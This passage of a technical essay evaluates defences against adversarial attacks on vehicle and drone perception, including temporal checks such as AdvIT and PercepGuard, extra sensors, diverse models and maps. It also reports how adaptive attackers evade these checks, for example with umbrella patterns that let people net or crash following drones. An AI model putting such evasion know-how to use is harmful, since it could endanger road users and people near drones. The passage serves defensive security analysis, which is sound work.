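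*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses light instead of print, placing an infrared display in front of a real sign and testing sign classifiers at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. The classifiers misread both a stop sign and a 30 km/h sign at all four distances, most often as "no vehicles". The wrong label for the 30 km/h sign often changed with distance. One classifier read it as a 70 km/h limit at 5 metres, "no vehicles" at 10 and "no passing" at 15. Any of these labels would hide the real limit, but an attacker who wanted a car to store one particular false sign would have less control, because the label would depend on the car's distance from the sign when it stored the reading.

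## Using time as a check, and finding evidence that fails separately

A consistency check tests whether the whole sequence of frames could have come from a real object, which a majority vote does not do. Suppose a car follows a van at 65 km/h, and a screen on the back of the van makes the car's detector label the van a person. If the attack works in all 30 frames captured in one second, a majority vote returns "person" by 30 to 0. But nobody can run at 65 km/h, and the detector's box around the supposed person is wider than it is tall. A check that compares the label with the movement can raise an alarm even though every frame has the wrong label.

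The check works because the attacker has changed the label, while the box still follows the real van. Each further frame of fast movement is evidence against the label instead of another vote for it. The check fails if the false label fits the evidence as well as the true one. A stop sign and a speed limit sign both stand still at the roadside and grow in the image at the same rate as a car approaches, so they can't be distinguished by movement.

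### Predicting one frame from another

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) checks whether a frame fits the frames just before it. It first estimates how far each pixel has moved since an earlier frame (the optical flow). It then shifts the earlier frame's pixels by those amounts, plus some random noise, to predict the current frame. The method runs the model on both this prediction, called a pseudo frame, and the current frame, and flags the current frame if the two outputs differ too much.

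A perturbation computed for one frame depends on that frame's exact pixels. The pseudo frame is made by shifting an earlier frame, which is either clean or carries a different perturbation. The shifting disturbs any perturbation it carries, so the model's output changes. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvIT detects more than 95% of adversarial frames and takes between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 0.033 seconds, so only the fastest version would keep up.

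Larger perturbations are harder to catch. Xiao and colleagues measured how often AdvIT ranked a random attacked frame as more suspicious than a random clean one. For object detection, when AdvIT compared each frame with one earlier frame, the rate was 98.3% if the attacker could change pixels by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels and 83.5% if the limit was 32 levels. Comparing each frame with five earlier ones raised the 83.5% to about 95%.

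AdvIT has much less evidence of an attack when every frame contains the same alteration. If a sign has a sticker on it, the optical flow carries the sticker into the pseudo frame. The model then makes the same mistake on the real and pseudo frames, so its outputs agree. *That Person Moves Like A Car* points out that universal adversarial patches can keep the flow consistent across frames in this way. Digital noise that varies smoothly over space and time has a similar effect. In tests on action recognisers, AdvIT did little better than chance against such noise, although it caught nearly all perturbations computed separately for each frame.

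AdvIT's measure for object detectors misses two kinds of attack. It matches each box in the pseudo frame with the box in the current frame that overlaps it most, whatever the label, and averages these overlaps. An attack that turns "stop sign" into "speed limit" without moving the box therefore leaves the score unchanged. A phantom object that appears only in the current frame doesn't lower the score either, because the measure starts from the boxes in the pseudo frame.

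Xiao and colleagues did test an adaptive attacker, who searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

L(current frame + δ) + average over the noise of Σ L(pseudo frame)

Here L is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and the sum covers the pseudo frames made from each earlier frame. The attacker used expectation over transformation with 30 noise samples per step, and the detection rate hardly changed. But δ alters only the current frame, so it can affect the pseudo frames only by distorting the flow estimate. A sticker alters all the frames at once, so it can get past the check more easily.

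Li and Velipasalar's check in *Weighted Average Precision* uses time differently, raising an alarm only if a score exceeds a threshold in three consecutive frames, about as many as an attacker needs to hijack a tracker. To compute the score, the system runs the detector on each frame and on a copy stored with fewer brightness levels, much as VisionGuard* uses a copy with altered brightness. The score measures how far the boxes and confidences differ, giving small boxes less weight because detections of small objects often change even in clean images.

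Li and Velipasalar report that this three-frame rule raised accuracy from 72.1% to 85.4% against a strong gradient-based attack, and from 69.5% to 74.6% against random noise. Elsewhere the paper gives about 83.8% for the single-frame check at what appears to be the same setting, so the gain against the gradient-based attack may be much smaller. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who could try to prevent the alarm by making the two outputs agree in one frame out of every three.

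### Checking the label against the movement

PercepGuard, built by Man and colleagues, uses only the output of the detector and tracker, not the pixels, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker used a sticker, a screen or a projector. For each object, it takes the sequence of boxes, each described by its centre, height and width. A small recurrent network, which updates a stored summary with every new box, predicts the object's class from this sequence alone. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

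The attacker in the tests has full knowledge of the detector and PercepGuard, and wants the detector to label a car as a person. An attacker who ignores PercepGuard only has to change the label. An adaptive attacker also has to change the boxes so that PercepGuard's recurrent network outputs "person", so they add a second loss to the search. PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of successful misclassifications by attackers who ignored it. The table shows its results against adaptive attackers.

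| Test data and attacked area | False alarms | Adaptive attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Real driving video, patch of 20 × 20 pixels | 5% | 98.7% |
| Real driving video, patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 5% | 85.7% |
| Real driving video, projection over more than half the image | 5% | 42.4% |
| Simulation with speed data, patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 8% | 99.4% |
| Simulation with speed data, large projection | 8% | 96.9% |

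The paper's summary gives a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 99% against adaptive attacks, but these figures come from different datasets. The real video had no speed data, and the detection rate on it depended heavily on how much of the image the attacker could change.

Speed data helps because a box shows only how an object moves relative to the camera. If two cars drive at the same speed, the one in front stays in the same place in the image, just as a standing pedestrian would if the camera car were parked. An attacker can then pass the car off as a pedestrian by making its box tall and narrow. If the network also receives the camera car's speed, say 50 km/h, a tall box that stays the same distance ahead is no longer plausible as a pedestrian.

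Man and colleagues say that PercepGuard needs only five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But they recorded their simulated video at five frames a second and report the same rate for their real video, so five frames covered most of a second. At 30 frames a second, five boxes would show far less movement. The check probably needs most of a second of video at any frame rate.

They also mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck, and in other runs aimed a projector at the truck from the car behind. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 85% and 99%. Both misses happened at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed for a pedestrian. The optimised patches made the boxes jump about more than in simulation, even when the attacker tried to control them, which made the attacks easier to detect.

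However, the screen was only large enough for patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the size that rarely got past PercepGuard in simulation. Man and colleagues estimate that the largest patches would need a 120-inch display costing about $40,000. That price is an obstacle for a vandal, but the road tests provide little evidence of how PercepGuard would perform against an attacker who can cover a large area cheaply with a printed sheet.

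PercepGuard can't detect a hiding attack, because an undetected object has no boxes to check. It also can't tell one traffic sign from another, because the simulated data put all signs in a single class. To catch a stop sign relabelled as a speed limit, a system would have to look for a sudden change in the label. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a language model received three frames with a stop sign labelled correctly, then frames in which an attacker had changed the label to a speed limit. The model flagged the sudden change as implausible, and the car prepared to stop. If the attacker put a sticker on the sign instead, the label might be wrong from the first detection, so there would be no change to notice.

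### Attacks designed to look consistent

In *FlyTrap*, an outside team (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested PercepGuard on drones that follow a person. They printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the drone's tracker lock onto a small part of the umbrella. The tracked box shrinks, as it would if the person were walking away, so the drone flies closer. The attacker can then catch the drone with a net gun or make it crash.

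Xie and colleagues tried this attack with and without requiring the false boxes to stay consistent over time. They tested it against PercepGuard and VOGUES. VOGUES checks that a separate detector agrees with the tracker and that the person's pose changes as a human pose should. The table shows alarm rates averaged over four trackers.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
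| Person with an ordinary umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed for the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

Staying consistent weakened the attack only a little. On the most vulnerable tracker, its score fell from 78.7% to 76.8% when the attacker designed it to evade PercepGuard, and to 69.4% for VOGUES. On another tracker, the added requirement improved the attack.

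This result is worse for PercepGuard than the 86% to 99% that Man and colleagues found, but the attacker's task was also easier. The object really was a person and kept that label, so the false boxes only had to match those of a person farther away. Xie and colleagues also used the version of PercepGuard without speed data. Their result shows that a check built for one kind of false output may miss another.

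An attack that causes only small errors can pass the check even if it wasn't designed to. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts another vehicle's bounding box so that the self-driving car predicts the wrong path for that vehicle. PercepGuard raised an alarm in 4 of 400 attacked scenes (1%), which is lower than its false alarm rate on ordinary driving video.

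### False alarms that come in runs

PercepGuard's 5% false alarm rate applies to whole tracks, not single frames. The real driving dataset has 1,600 videos of 40 seconds each and about 130,000 objects, so roughly two new objects appear every second. If 5% of all these objects set off a false alarm, a car would get one about every ten seconds. Man and colleagues tested only about 5,000 of the objects, so the rate for the rest may differ.

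At that rate, almost every alarm is false. If one object in a million carried an attack and PercepGuard detected 99% of attacks, only about one alarm in 50,000 would be real. A car can't brake hard for every alarm. Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planner instead of telling it to ignore the object.

When a check judges every frame, the effect of a 5% false alarm rate depends on how the alarms cluster. The next table uses the earlier two-state model of persistent errors at 30 frames a second, first with independent false alarms and then with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames.

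| | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| How often a false alarm begins | 1.4 times a second | Every 7 seconds |
| Average length | 1.05 frames | 10.5 frames |
| How often one lasts at least three frames | Every 4.7 minutes | Every 8.6 seconds |

In both cases, the alarm is on in 5% of frames. If the false alarms are independent, requiring three in a row, as Li and Velipasalar do, removes all but one in 400. If they are correlated, it removes only 18%. Engineers therefore need to know how many false alarms occur per hour of driving and how long they last, as well as the share of frames affected.

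False alarms can also have a common cause. In Xie and colleagues' tests, VOGUES raised an alarm for 66.3% of people holding an ordinary umbrella, compared with 3.7% without one. If those rates held on other streets, a drone or car might go for weeks with few false alarms and then raise one for most pedestrians on the first rainy day. Someone would probably turn the check off or raise its threshold, which would help an attacker.

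### Programs that failed together

A designer can add evidence unaffected by an attack instead of looking for signs of the attack. This helps only if the new evidence fails at different times from the old, and building it separately doesn't guarantee that.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence decision. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million test inputs, and several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were hard to handle, and different people made mistakes on them.

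The same can happen with images, as Shankar and colleagues found with difficult video frames and Gottschalk and colleagues with separately trained networks. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation makes joint failures far more common than they would be if the errors were independent. To find out whether a second source of evidence helps, engineers have to run both sources on the same encounters and count how often both fail. For attacks, they have to repeat the count with an attacker who targets both.

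### Other viewpoints

Frames taken farther apart share fewer causes of error. But if a stop sign stands 3 metres to the side, the viewing angle changes only from about 7° to 12° over the 11 metres in which the car has to decide. Spacing out the frames saves computing time and avoids counting nearly identical frames as separate evidence, but the car still sees the sign from nearly the same angle.

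Several cameras on the same car don't add much independent evidence either. *AD²* (2026) describes a network that checks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between two successive time steps. This could expose an attacker who tampers with one camera's images. But when two cameras a metre apart view a sign from 25 metres, their viewing angles differ by only about 2°, so a sticker that fools one will probably fool the other.

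A camera on another vehicle or a lamp post could have a very different view. At close range, Yuan and Zhang's printed patches almost never worked from more than 45° to the side. But traffic signs face the traffic they are meant for, so a camera far to the side may not be able to read them. Separate viewpoints are therefore more useful for detecting vehicles and pedestrians than for reading signs.

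### A second kind of sensor

Lidar measures where surfaces are, so a sticker that changes a van's colours hardly affects it. If the camera misses the van, lidar can still detect something solid ahead. For this reason, Man and colleagues suggest using lidar to catch objects hidden from the camera, as long as the attacker doesn't also fool the lidar. Lidar is less useful for signs, because it can find a flat plate on a post but may not be able to tell what is printed on it.

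In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues showed that a single 3D-printed object with an altered shape can deceive both sensors. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the laser reflections, so altering it can make both sensors fail together, whereas a printed pattern usually doesn't. Lidar also has its own weaknesses, as Yu and colleagues' cardboard attack showed in 2025.

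In simulation, Man and colleagues measured how much each added sensor contributed to PercepGuard. They gave it the camera car's speed from a wheel sensor and the other vehicle's relative speed from lidar, then let an adaptive attacker falsify different combinations of inputs.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and wheel speed sensor | 85.3% |
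| All of them | 72.7% |

Losing the lidar hardly mattered, because its reading partly repeated what the camera already showed. When the car in front gets 2% closer, its box grows by about 2%, so the sequence of boxes contains information about relative speed. The wheel sensor was more valuable because the boxes don't show how fast the camera car itself is moving. An attacker would also have to get within a few centimetres of the car to interfere with the wheel sensor.

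When the attacker controlled all the sensors, PercepGuard with extra inputs did worse than the version that used only boxes, which had a detection rate of 85.7% on real video. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ. Man and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's greater capacity, which gives an attacker more to exploit. Extra inputs protect a system only if the attacker can't tamper with all of them.

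### A differently built model

A second network running on the same images is cheaper than a second sensor. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the output of a detector, which draws boxes around objects, with that of a segmentation network, which marks the pixels belonging to each object. If the two outputs disagree, the system flags a possible attack. The method needs no examples of attacks and no additional training, but it depends on the attack fooling one network more than the other.

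How well an attack transfers from one network to another varies with how different the networks are. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) tested attacks on networks that recognise actions in video. It built each attack on one convolutional network, a type that scans an image with small filters, then tried it on four other convolutional networks and on four transformers, which compare all parts of the input with one another.

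| Attack | Network it was built on | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT, an earlier attack | 99% | 66% to 97% | 4% to 11% |
| ReToMe-VA | 97% | 61% to 90% | 25% to 40% |

A second convolutional network would have been a poor check because it would have made the same mistake most of the time. Transformers resisted the earlier attack almost completely, but the newer attack fooled them several times as often as the earlier one did. An engineer who measured the models' diversity with only the earlier attack would have greatly overestimated it.

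Results for physical attacks from 2025 also vary widely. Xie and colleagues scored their umbrella patterns by how far they shrank the tracked box. The patterns scored 53.6% on average against the tracker each was made for, but 4.0% against the others. A simpler design scored 33.9% and 13.1% respectively. One of the simpler patterns looked somewhat like a standing person, which may explain the better transfer, since every tracker has to recognise people. Despite the low scores against other trackers, the umbrellas worked on three commercial drones whose software the team didn't know, and demonstrations ended with the drones captured or crashed.

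Older attacks for hiding traffic signs from detectors rarely transferred to commercial cars, but Ma and colleagues' DiffSign posters fooled a range of detectors most of the time. Those posters contain features that detectors generally associate with the real sign, so using a different network doesn't help much.

Transfer tests also assume that the attacker prepares for only one network. An attacker who knows both networks can add their losses together and search for a pattern that fools both, as the adaptive attacker did with the detector and PercepGuard. A second model makes that search harder, but measuring how much harder requires attacking both models together.

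### A map

A map can list a stop sign that the camera fails to see. A sticker on the sign doesn't change the map, and the map entry may be older than the sticker. Maps fail for other reasons, such as roadworks, new signs or data errors. These failures last until the next update and affect every car that uses the same map, so driving past again doesn't correct them.

Suppose a sticker hides a sign from the camera in 90% of encounters, and the map lacks 2% of signs. If missing map entries are unrelated to stickers, both sources fail in 1.8% of encounters. A car that slows down when either source reports a stop sign would miss far fewer altered signs. It would also slow down for removed signs that are still on the map, and a false sign would need to deceive only one source.

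The benefit disappears if the software treats the map as one more frame. If 27 of 30 frames miss the sign, adding the map makes the vote 27 to 4, and the car still drives on. The software has to first combine the 30 frames into a single camera reading, then compare it with the map.
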